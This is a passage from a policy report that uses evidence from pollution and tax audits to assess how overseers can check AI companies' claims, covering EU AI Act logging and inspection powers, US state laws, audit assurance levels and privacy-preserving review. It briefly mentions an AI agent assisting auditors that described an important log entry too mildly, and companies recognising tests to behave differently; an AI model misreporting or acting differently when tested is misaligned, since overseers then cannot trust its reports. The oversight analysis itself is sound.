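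The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Still, there are good reasons to combine them. If plants could choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep getting work despite the rechecks. If nobody repeated the readings, an assigned auditor could take the higher fee and invent the figures. An AI company that picks and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest, but rechecks may be harder to carry out. They worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same chimney soon afterwards. An AI audit is harder to repeat if the company has since changed its system or deleted the logs.

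The new system was fairly cheap. Duflo and colleagues, in their 2013 report for the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, put the extra cost at about $400 a year per plant for proper audits and $180 for the rechecks.

The same report gives preliminary results for a simpler remedy, sending government inspectors more often. Inspectors visited 481 randomly chosen plants an average of 3.1 times a year, compared with 1.4 times for 480 others. The regulator cited the first group for violations more than twice as often. Yet their pollution was only about 0.1 standard deviations lower, which could have been due to chance. The margin of error also includes an effect as large as the audit reform's, so the experiment does not prove that inspections are useless.

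The penalties probably explain the weak effect. The extra inspections led to more letters and threats of closure, but not to a clear increase in closures, disconnections of water or electricity, or other costly measures. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the regulator may already have known about most of the worst polluters, in which case it would have learned little it could act on from extra visits.

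## Tax audits and third-party reports: what they detect and what they miss

Unlike most pollution regulators, tax offices have records of the same money from both sides of a transaction. The taxpayer files a return, which is a self-attestation. Employers, banks and other payers report what they paid in a *third-party report*. Auditors can then demand bank statements, invoices and receipts, and question the taxpayer about them.

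Suppose an electrician earns $50,000 from an employer and $10,000 from private jobs paid in cash. If she leaves $5,000 of her wages off her tax return, an automated comparison with her employer's report will reveal the gap at almost no cost. If she leaves out $5,000 from the cash jobs, there is no report to compare with her return. An auditor might see that she bought more cable than her declared jobs needed, but the tax office can audit only a small share of returns. In many countries the employer also *withholds* tax, deducting it from wages and sending it straight to the tax office. The electrician could then evade tax on her wages only by claiming a refund.

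### The Danish experiment

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, measured how much difference third-party reports make. In a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers, the tax office thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately left the rest unaudited. The next year, it wrote to randomly chosen people in both groups, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit.

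Auditors in Denmark found that people had failed to declare about 42% of the income that no third party reported, but only about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported. The overall evasion rate was about 2%, because third parties report about 95% of income there.

Lack of opportunity explains the low overall evasion rate better than unusual honesty among Danes, since the same population hid two-fifths of the income that nobody else reported. The letters and the earlier audits support this explanation. Both led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties reported, where there was almost nothing left to correct. The true evasion rate for self-reported income is probably above 42%, since auditors cannot find every cash payment.

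A third-party report is only useful if the third party is independent. An S corporation, a type of US company whose owners pay the tax on its profits, reports each owner's share to the tax office. But 66% of these companies had a single shareholder in 2017, according to *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025). That owner can often control both their own tax return and the report that is supposed to confirm it.

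### Misreporting in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax office, sorts income by how visible it is to third parties. Its *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) gives the rates for three of the four groups below, based on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. The remaining rate, 17%, comes from an earlier IRS estimate that Guyton and colleagues cite.

| What the IRS receives from others | Main types of income | Share misreported | Projected tax lost in 2022 |
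|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial reports and withheld tax | Wages | 1% | $9 billion |
| Substantial reports | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% | $22 billion |
| Some reports | Partnership and S corporation income, capital gains | 17% | $71 billion |
| Little or nothing | Sole proprietors' profits, rents, farm income | 55% | $179 billion |

The pattern resembles Denmark's, but these results do not come from an experiment. Sole proprietors keep more complicated accounts than employees, so they probably also make more honest mistakes, and the IRS cannot reliably separate mistakes from evasion. *Tax Fraud* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimates that deliberate fraud causes losses of $116 billion to $304 billion a year. The estimate uses simulations to allow for undetected fraud.

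The *tax gap* is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The IRS projected that people paid 85% of their 2022 tax on time, leaving a gap of $696 billion. The share was also 85% in 2014–2016, but this is weak evidence that behaviour stayed the same, because the projection mostly assumes it did. The IRS (2024) calculated that raising the share by one percentage point would bring in about $46 billion.

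Newer estimates of the tax gap are overdue. The IRS had planned an update for autumn 2025, according to *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* by Johnson, who was the agency's chief data officer when it made the 2022 projections. The agency's head had questioned how useful the estimates were and ordered a review of the methods. The 2022 figures were still the latest on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). The $606 billion in that title is the part of the gap that remains after late payments and enforcement.

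### From random audits to an estimate of what auditors missed

Most IRS audits target returns that look suspicious, so their results are a poor guide to taxpayers in general. To estimate misreporting, the IRS also audits a random sample under its National Research Program. The IRS samples high earners at a higher rate, then weights the results to correct for this. If it audits one in 1,000 ordinary returns and one in 50 from high earners, each ordinary return counts 1,000 times and each high earner's return counts 50 times. For the tax years 2006 to 2013, the program covered 105,167 taxpayers, including 12,003 in the top 1% by reported income.

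Auditors miss things even when they examine a return closely. To correct for this, the IRS uses *detection-controlled estimation*, a statistical model that infers the missed amount from differences between auditors. Suppose auditors receive similar returns by chance. They find an average of $500 in unreported income per return, but the best of them finds $1,000. If the best auditor misses nothing, the true average is $1,000, the typical detection rate is 50%, and the IRS should multiply what its auditors found by two:

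multiplier = 1 / average detection rate

The real model works on the same principle but also accounts for the features of each return. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the adjustment raised the estimate of individual tax lost through underreporting in 2014–2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, a multiplier of about 1.9. The effect was larger for income in 2008–2013, when Guyton and colleagues calculate that auditors detected underreporting of 3.8% of true income and the model raised this to 10.7%.

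Almost half of the $278 billion therefore depends on assumptions about auditors. The estimate could be too low, because even the best auditors may miss some unreported income. In the example, if the best auditor found only 80% of it, the true average would be $1,250 and the multiplier 2.5. The estimate could also be too high. If managers gave the best auditor the most suspicious returns, that auditor would find more without being more skilled. An auditor who wrongly rejects lawful deductions will also look very good, because the studies use auditors' recommendations before taxpayers can appeal. If $200 of the best auditor's $1,000 were wrong and the other auditors made no such mistakes, the multiplier should be 1.6.

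The model also estimates total undetected income better than it shows who earned it. When Guyton and colleagues allocated that income in several reasonable ways, the estimated underreporting rate for the top 0.1% of earners varied by about 10 percentage points. GAO criticised the IRS for never having analysed the causes of the undetected underreporting, and the IRS agreed to analyse them.

An overseer of an AI company could use the same method by giving several reviewers random samples of transcripts and comparing how many violations each finds. If one reviewer consistently finds twice as many as the others, and a second check confirms those violations, the others are missing at least half. The comparison would not measure violations that no reviewer can recognise.

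### What random audits miss among top earners

The random audits of 2006–2013 found that people across most of the income distribution had failed to report 4% to 5% of their true income, compared with only 0.6% for the top 0.01%. Guyton and colleagues argue that the lower figure mostly reflects the limits of what auditors could detect rather than greater honesty among the very rich.

They compared the random audits with the IRS's ordinary, targeted ones. From 2007 to 2013, the targeted audits covered 17% of the top 0.01% by income each year and recommended $967 million a year in additional tax. Even if everyone the IRS did not audit had paid in full, the group would have evaded at least 1.2% of its tax. The estimate from the random audits was less than 0.05%. Chance could explain this gap, because the random sample contained few people with such high incomes. But if the targeted audits found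 no more than half of the group's evasion, which seems likely given how few people they covered, the random audits almost certainly missed some of it.

Much of the missing income was abroad. In 2008 the US government began a crackdown on hidden foreign accounts, and tens of thousands of people disclosed theirs. Guyton and colleagues identified 187 people who were randomly audited before first disclosing an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011. Auditors had flagged a foreign-account violation in fewer than five of these cases. In most of them, auditors had not been looking, because the programme only began checking specifically for such accounts with tax year 2009. But even among the 41 people audited after that change, auditors flagged fewer than five. Nearly 7% of the top 0.01% appear on the researchers' lists of people who disclosed accounts, so hidden accounts were not rare in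 this group.

Private businesses are probably the larger problem. The highest earners receive up to 45% of their reported income through partnerships and S corporations, but auditors examining the owners rarely checked the companies' records. These individual audits found that owners had underreported 4.6% of their income from the businesses. When the IRS randomly audited 4,515 S corporations directly for 2003 and 2004, it found that they had underreported 19.5% of their profits. Even those audits may have missed elaborate schemes. They found little wrong at large companies with very rich owners, yet those owners often used a type of insurance arrangement that the IRS considers abusive.

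When Guyton and colleagues added estimates for offshore accounts and private businesses, the share of all unreported income that belonged to the top 1% rose from 11.4% to 33%. Their estimates ranged from 21% under more cautious assumptions to 44% under less cautious ones. Auten and Splinter put the share at about 18%, using methods that rely more heavily on the audit data. The figures describe a period before 2014, when foreign banks had to start reporting Americans' accounts to the IRS, so offshore evasion may have fallen since.

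Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern by adding a fixed cost of concealment to the deterrence model described earlier. Suppose it costs $200,000 to set up shell companies and pay advisers. That is more than it is worth to someone who would save $20,000 in tax, but only a tenth of the gain for someone who would save $2 million. More frequent audits can make concealment more attractive if auditors cannot detect it.

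Detection-controlled estimation cannot correct for the hidden accounts that audits missed, because it compares auditors who find more with those who find less, and almost no auditor found these accounts. The IRS had to use court orders instead to make banks hand over data on unnamed customers, and later received regular reports from foreign banks.

### Evasion moves to the lines nobody checks

When a tax office obtains a new third-party report, taxpayers can correct the line it covers and offset the change elsewhere on the return. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal studied this in Ecuador in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017). The tax office wrote to thousands of companies to tell them that their declared revenue was lower than reports from customers and other sources implied. When the letter gave the figure the office had calculated, companies that amended their returns tended to raise their declared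 revenue to match it. But for every extra dollar of revenue, they also reported 96 cents of extra costs, so the office collected very little additional tax.

For example, a company might declare revenue of $600,000 and costs of $550,000, for a profit of $50,000. In its letter, the tax office cites revenue of $700,000. The company adds the missing $100,000 but also reports another $96,000 in costs, so its taxable profit rises to just $54,000. Some of these costs may be real, because a business that hides sales may also hide the purchases behind them. But so many companies are unlikely to have forgotten almost exactly as much cost as revenue.

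Since 2011, payment companies in the United States have had to report each merchant's card sales to the IRS. *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (Slemrod et al., 2017) found that sole proprietors who seemed most likely to have been hiding card sales raised their reported receipts by up to 24%, but also reported higher expenses, which offset much of the effect on their tax. Across all small businesses, the effect was small. Card reports don't cover cash, so a merchant whose true sales are half cash can declare little more than the card total and still match the report.

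The new reports were still useful. They made false revenue figures harder to sustain, and inflated costs at least give an auditor something specific to question. But a tax office that looked only at reported revenue would have greatly overestimated its success. The same could happen if an overseer checked an AI company's incident counts against customers' complaints, because the company might report every incident but classify more of them as minor. The overseer should therefore also look at related figures, such as the number of incidents in each severity category.

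### The paper trail in value-added tax

Value-added tax (VAT) gives businesses a reason to report on each other. Each business charges tax on its sales, deducts the tax it paid on its purchases, and sends the difference to the tax office. With a rate of 20%, the tax on a suit might look like this:

| Seller | Price before tax | Tax charged | Tax deducted | Tax paid to the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
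| Mill, selling cloth to the tailor | €100 | €20 | €0 | €20 |
| Tailor, selling the suit to the shop | €250 | €50 | €20 | €30 |
| Shop, selling the suit to a customer | €400 | €80 | €50 | €30 |

If the tailor declares a sale of only €150, it saves €20 in tax. But the shop wants to deduct the full €50, so it will insist on an invoice for €250 and report that figure. The two businesses gain from errors in opposite directions, so their records are good checks on each other as long as somebody compares them.

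The arrangement fails at the last sale because the customer can't deduct the tax and has no reason to keep the receipt. A shop that leaves the sale of the suit out of its accounts avoids €80 in tax and can still deduct the €50 it paid the tailor. Businesses can also use fake invoices to deduct tax on purchases that never happened. The tax office can find these only if it checks whether the supposed seller exists and declared the sale.

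*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested how paper trails affect tax evasion, using two randomised experiments with more than 400,000 firms in Chile. In one, the tax office sent some firms a letter suggesting that it might audit them. The firms then paid more tax, but the letter had less effect on the sales they reported to other businesses than on those they reported to consumers, as one would expect if invoices between businesses were already discouraging evasion. In the other, the office told randomly chosen firms suspected of evasion that it was going to audit them. Their suppliers then paid more tax too, presumably because an audit of a customer's purchases would expose any sales the suppliers had hidden.

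Tax offices can also give consumers a reason to help record sales. The Brazilian state of São Paulo gave shoppers rebates and lottery tickets for requesting receipts with their tax number on them. Naritomi estimates in *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (2019) that retailers' reported revenue rose by at least 21% over four years.

### Cash registers that delete sales

At the final sale, the tax office must rely heavily on the seller's cash register, and some sellers use software to falsify it. *Phantomware* is a hidden function in the register's own program, while a *zapper* is a separate program that the owner runs from a memory stick. Both delete some cash sales after the customers have left, then renumber the remaining receipts and recalculate the totals. Some also adjust the stock records.

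Suppose a restaurant sells 200 meals in an evening, and the owner deletes 40 of the sales from the register and takes the cash for them. The register now shows receipts numbered 1 to 160 and a total that matches the money in the till. An auditor who sees only the register will find a log that looks complete and consistent. Records outside the register can reveal the fraud, for example if a customer has kept receipt number 187 or the butcher's invoices show that the restaurant bought 200 steaks.

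Several governments have responded by requiring a sealed recorder. In Quebec, restaurants have had to attach one to their cash registers since 2011. The register sends each sale to the recorder, which stores it and prints a signed code on the customer's receipt. The owner can still delete the sale from the register but not from the recorder. An inspector who eats in the restaurant can scan the code and later check that the sale is still in the recorder. In Hungary, registers also send their data to the tax office automatically.

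The OECD's *Technology Tools to Tackle Tax Evasion and Tax Fraud* (2017) credits the Quebec recorders with recovering about 1.2 billion Canadian dollars and reports that VAT revenue in the Hungarian industries concerned rose by 15% in the first year. These figures come from the governments that introduced the systems. The Hungarian figure compares revenue before and after the change, so some of the increase may have come from economic growth or other measures. The recorders probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

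A sealed recorder, like any tamper-evident log, protects only what is entered in it. A waiter can take cash without entering the meal. For this reason, these systems also require the business to give every customer a receipt, and inspectors make test purchases. Many shops and restaurants would probably find it harder to hide a sale from both the recorder and the customer.

### What audits cost and bring in

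*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) combines the IRS's internal cost records with the results of in-person audits from 2010 to 2014. On average, these audits initially brought in a little over $2 for every dollar they cost. The researchers also followed people whom the IRS had audited at random, and estimated that the extra revenue from their later returns was about three times the initial amount. With both included, another dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners would yield more than $12, and a dollar spent on people with below-median incomes about $5.

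Most of the benefit therefore comes from what people do after the audit, and an agency that counted only the tax it recovered directly would do too few audits. Even $12 may be too low, because it excludes the extra tax paid by people who hear about somebody else's audit. But the figures describe the audits the IRS was doing at the time, and the yield would probably fall if it did many more.

Complicated businesses are expensive to audit but can still be good targets. Guyton and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hess and colleagues that found audits of partnerships owned through several layers of other businesses brought in $20 for every dollar spent, compared with $10 for simple partnerships. Yet from 2011 to 2019, the IRS's audit rate for partnerships and S corporations fell by more than 80%, to about one return in 2,000.

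Total revenue is a poor guide to whether cuts to enforcement matter. *IRS tax revenue reaches record high, but enforcement fell* (Cohn, 2026) reports that taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion in the 2025 financial year, 13.2% more than two years earlier before adjusting for inflation, while enforcement fell. Revenue rises with incomes and prices, and undetected evasion does not appear in the accounts. Random audits could show whether compliance has changed, but their results take years. The IRS published its estimate for 2014–2016 in October 2022.

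Audits also burden the people the IRS examines, including those who did nothing wrong. They have to find old records, may need to pay an accountant, and sometimes wait months for a refund. A random audit is especially hard to justify to an honest taxpayer, since nothing on the return prompted it. The IRS designed the National Research Program partly to reduce this burden, replacing an older program in which auditors checked every line of the return. The IRS is now testing AI models that choose returns for the sample more efficiently, though GAO found that the agency had not finished documenting how the models work.

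Audits can also burden some groups more than others. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn et al., 2023) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency does not record race. Much of the difference arose among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers, whom the IRS can audit cheaply by post. Because the IRS favored the returns that were easiest to audit, it focused less on those with the most unpaid tax.

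## Legal powers, access, confidentiality and cost

The law lets tax auditors demand bank statements and receipts. To check an AI company's claims against its logs, an overseer needs a similar power to demand evidence, but many AI laws only make companies keep records or publish statements. An overseer cannot use a log it has no right to ask for. A statement that a company publishes under a legal duty is still a self-attestation, although a penalty for false statements gives the company more reason to be careful.

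### Duties to keep records in the EU

The EU AI Act's record-keeping rules cover *high-risk* AI systems, such as software for hiring, lending, education or policing. *Article 12*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Developers of other high-risk systems have more freedom to decide what to log.

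*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together. Such logs do not record confusion over who was responsible or oversight that nobody exercised, which cause many serious failures. In Zhao's example of the email to a press address, the log contained a confirmation but could not show whether anyone with authority had approved the email.

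Under Article 19, reproduced by the consultancy activeMind.legal, the developer has to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, has five years to act against a violation in the systems it supervises, so a company could lawfully delete the log of a violation four and a half years before that deadline. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into such a system, the Office can take four months to say whether it will act. It can order a company to preserve records, but the order has to arrive before the company deletes them.

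None of these logging duties applies yet. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, partly because technical standards were not ready (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The law firm Cooley gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

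Article 72 requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release under a written plan. The original wording, in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, required the Commission to adopt a template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The amended law requires only guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, according to the recitals on EUR-Lex. Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. The amendments postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but not Articles 72 and 73, so both articles probably have little effect until those rules apply.

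### What EU officials can demand

Article 21 gives authorities access to a high-risk system's automatic logs if they make a reasoned request. This is the Act's clearest right to raw logs, and it takes effect at the same time as the logging duty. The European Commission's *Article 74* also gives them full access to the documentation and the training and testing data they need for their work. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

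Different rules apply to general-purpose models such as Fable 5, and officials have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) describes the Commission's power to request the documents the Act requires developers to write, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. That could include extracts from logs, but the company would choose and export them, so the Commission should also ask how the company selected them.

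If this information is not enough, or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), its access can include the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Neither text mentions logs of customers' conversations, so a company might dispute whether an evaluation extends to them.

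The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging of its tests. This makes it harder for the company to recognise the tests and treat them differently, as Volkswagen's software did. Because the company's log will then have a gap, the Commission needs its own record of every request and reply so that disputed findings can be checked later.

The amendments also gave the AI Office powers over AI systems built by the developer of their underlying general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's own app, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, examine data on any medium, copy records, question staff and inspect remotely. A company that refuses an inspection can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that would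 be up to €5 million a day.

These inspection powers are the Act's strongest means of obtaining raw logs before December 2027. However, the AI Office can use them only to enforce the Act, which until then mainly bans certain uses of such systems and sets rules on disclosing and labelling AI content. A hospital that runs Fable 5 through its own software remains under national supervision, so different authorities can be responsible for the developer's logs and the hospital's.

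Many developers have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Gomez and colleagues describe its eighth commitment, which requires a company to assign responsibility for checking how it manages systemic risk and to report the results to its board. The code lets the company decide whether insiders or outsiders do the checking. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, but the code gives officials no right to search logs.

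### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mostly requires companies to publish and report. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They can leave trade secrets out of what they publish, but must keep the full version for five years. The law has no routine procedure for officials to inspect logs, although the attorney general could seek them in a lawsuit over a suspected violation.

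New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. It shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Brundage and colleagues judge that the California and New York laws fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. Neither law covers harms such as addiction to AI.

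A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand far more than either state can. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to hand over their code, training data and weights on request, but it is less clear about records of how the systems are used. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

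| Rule | Main duty | Applies from | Could an official see raw logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26 | Keep logs and give authorities access | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, on a reasoned request |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Monitor systems and report serious incidents | In practice, the same dates | Not under these articles alone |
| AI Act, Article 91 | Supply documents and information about a model | 2 August 2026 | Possibly, as extracts |
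| AI Act, Article 92 | Give access to a model | 2 August 2026 | Possibly, if access to the infrastructure includes them |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Submit to AI Office inspections | 2 August 2026 | Yes, for the systems it supervises |
| EU code of practice | Report to the board and the AI Office | On signing | No |
| California's SB 53 | Publish frameworks and report incidents | 1 January 2026 | Not routinely |
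| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols and report incidents | 1 January 2027 | Not routinely |

### Four levels of assurance

A legal right to see records does not determine how thoroughly anyone examines them. Under Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), how much confidence an audit can give depends on the auditor's access and time. Each level includes the access granted at the level below it.

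| Level | Access | Duration | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with and without filters; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Differences between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
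| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training and test logs; computing records; governance records; interviews | Months at least | Carelessness; favourable results picked from many runs; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, detailed logs and continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Several years | Most concealment; large undeclared training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
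| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs everywhere; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit consists mostly of tests and relies heavily on the company's own statements. Auditors start sampling training and test logs at AAL-2 and get detailed logs only at AAL-3. A company could therefore truthfully advertise an outside audit in which nobody compared its claims with its operating records. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

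In January 2026 the researchers considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. Several of them work for organisations that test or certify AI systems and so might gain from more auditing, though they are open in their scale about what the cheaper audits would miss.

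METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 has some features of AAL-2. At OpenAI, the investigators read full transcripts and interviewed staff, but they had only six days on site and the company limited their questions. At Anthropic, METR read unpublished examples for one review and had deeper access for another. Neither company gave it the months of broad access that AAL-2 requires. The European Commission can now demand access to weights and infrastructure. This resembles the access in AAL-3, but AAL-3 also requires years of continuous monitoring.

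Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty. The figure for AAL-4 looks low because it is the same as for AAL-3, even though AAL-4 adds several independent teams and destructive tests of hardware samples. Long transcripts can make an audit expensive. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of model access to analyse just over a thousand transcripts. That amount is within the range estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit.

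Time may be as big a problem for audits as money. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a four-month audit could end after the model it examined has been replaced. They expect findings about logging, access controls and monitoring to stay accurate for longer, because companies change these less often than their models. Checking these systems also relies more on ordinary IT auditing skills and less on scarce AI specialists.

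### Objections to handing over records

Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen AI research from at least two leading developers. An auditor who works for several companies could carry ideas from one to another, and US export controls could bar foreign experts from seeing some technical details. But companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict contracts. EU rules require the Commission's experts to keep business secrets confidential and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment.

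Customers who give an overseer their own logs face a similar risk, because a company accused of a violation has a right to see the evidence. The European Commission deals with this by showing the full documents only to named outside lawyers and experts, who may not pass them on to the company they represent. The company gets versions with the business secrets removed. This makes it safer for a customer, such as a hospital, to report on a supplier, although details such as the date and type of incident might still identify the customer.

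Users' privacy is a stronger objection, since people discuss illnesses, legal trouble and family problems with AI systems. Many checks do not require anyone to read those conversations. An overseer can match filter decisions to bills using times and request numbers, or use only a log's fingerprints to confirm that nobody has changed it. But experts must read real messages to estimate how many dangerous requests a filter misses. In the earlier example they read 10,000 of 10 million, or 0.1% of a month's traffic. The company can remove names and account details first, but a message may still reveal who wrote it.

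A regulator that collected logs from every large AI company would also create an attractive target for hackers. It can reduce this danger by leaving the logs with the companies, under an order to preserve them, and copying only the entries it needs. A daily or hourly fingerprint of the logs would let it detect later changes. A company could still destroy the originals, but the fingerprints would prove that they had existed.

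Small firms would struggle to afford an audit. An AAL-1 audit at $300,000 would take 10% of a start-up's $3 million annual revenue. The EU amendments simplify paperwork for smaller firms but do not exempt them from Article 12. Logging itself can be cheap, so it makes sense to require basic logs widely and limit expensive audits to large developers or dangerous uses. Size is an imperfect guide to risk, however, because a small firm can remove the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download.

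The best-supported objection is that regulators will collect more data than they can analyse. India's regulators, for example, make little use of their continuous emissions readings in enforcement. A service with 10 million requests a month would produce 60 million log entries in six months, and reading them all at two minutes each would take 1,000 people a year. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Many countries would therefore struggle to handle even short reports, let alone logs.

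This is a good argument against routinely sending every log to the government, but a weaker one against giving officials a right to request particular logs, because they can start with a claim and request only the records that would test it. They still need enough staff. The recitals of the EU amendments say the Commission should give the AI Office adequate staff and money, but leave the amounts to the normal budget process.

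### Looking at records without taking them away

The simplest way to keep records confidential is to have auditors examine them at the company. Buyers of companies use *clean rooms*, isolated physical or digital spaces where a small team can study confidential files without taking copies. Working at the company also lets auditors follow unexpected leads and ask staff what an entry means. But the company supplies the computers and may be able to see which files the auditors open, so it could learn what they suspect. If it also runs the searches, it can leave out records, deliberately or by mistake. Auditors should run their own searches and check the results against records from elsewhere.

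Secure enclaves can let an auditor's program analyse data that the auditor never sees, while keeping the program's tests hidden from the company. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems not in public use. Enclaves work best for a fixed calculation, such as a test score. They are less useful when an investigator does not yet know what to look for, because both sides normally have to approve the program in advance.

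With *aggregated queries*, the overseer sends a question and gets back only a total, for example the number of requests without a filter decision. Totals can still reveal private details. If all customers together had 412 blocked requests and all customers except one hospital had 409, the hospital had three. The company can prevent such comparisons by adding random noise to each answer, a technique called *differential privacy*. In a common version, the noise *X* follows this rule:

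P(|X| > t) = e^(−t/b)

A larger *b* means more noise and more privacy. With *b* = 10, the noise changes a count by no more than about 30 in 95% of cases. That hardly affects a count of a million requests, but a true count of three serious incidents could be reported as anything from −27 to 33. Adding noise therefore works for claims about how many people use a system and how often, but is useless for finding rare failures. The overseer also has to confirm that the company ran the query on the complete log.

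*Automated summaries* use an AI model to read the records and describe what it finds. They can cover far more text than people can, and leave out names and technical secrets. But the model can miss an important entry or describe it too mildly, as one of the agents that helped METR's investigators did. An overseer can measure the error rate by adding invented incidents to the records and reading a random sample of the originals. If the company chooses the model and writes its instructions, the summary is only a little better than the company's own account.

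A careful overseer would combine these methods. It could use totals to find days with missing filter decisions, ask for summaries of the transcripts from those days, and read the most worrying transcripts on site. It would also read some transcripts from ordinary days, in case there were problems that didn't show up in the totals or summaries.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

The easiest arrangement is for the company to choose and pay an outside auditor. This can start without a new law, and the company can pick an auditor whose security it trusts. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat experiment shows that reports can be more truthful when plants don't choose or pay their auditors.

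An internal audit team, which reports to the board, is a cheaper and more secure alternative. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement in which a senior employee runs the audits and brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material can stay with employees, while the specialists add independence. This arrangement should catch many honest mistakes, and it gives the board information that managers might not volunteer. It offers much less protection if the board would benefit from a false claim.

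A regulator can instead choose the auditor and make the company pay. EU law already does this for certain high-risk systems that need an outside assessment before release. The Commission assigns the work to an approved testing body, and the developer pays that body directly. The AI Office can also appoint its own auditors and recover the full cost of its supervision if it finds a violation. If it finds none, the public pays. This spares honest companies the expense, but the Office then needs a budget large enough to investigate companies that may have done nothing wrong.

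Appointment by a regulator does not guarantee independence either, because few people have the necessary skills, and the organisations with the most experience of testing these models often gained it by working with the developers. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a general-purpose model, it has to consider any contracts the expert had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission could exclude many of the best candidates if it reads this rule strictly, but a loose reading would let in people who hope to work for the companies again.

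Brundage and colleagues would tighten the rules for auditors as the level of assurance rises. At AAL-1, auditors would only have to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they would also need income from several sources and a waiting period between jobs in industry and auditing. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also want a non-profit body, working to government-approved standards, to oversee the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Their model is the US non-profit that oversees auditors of company accounts.

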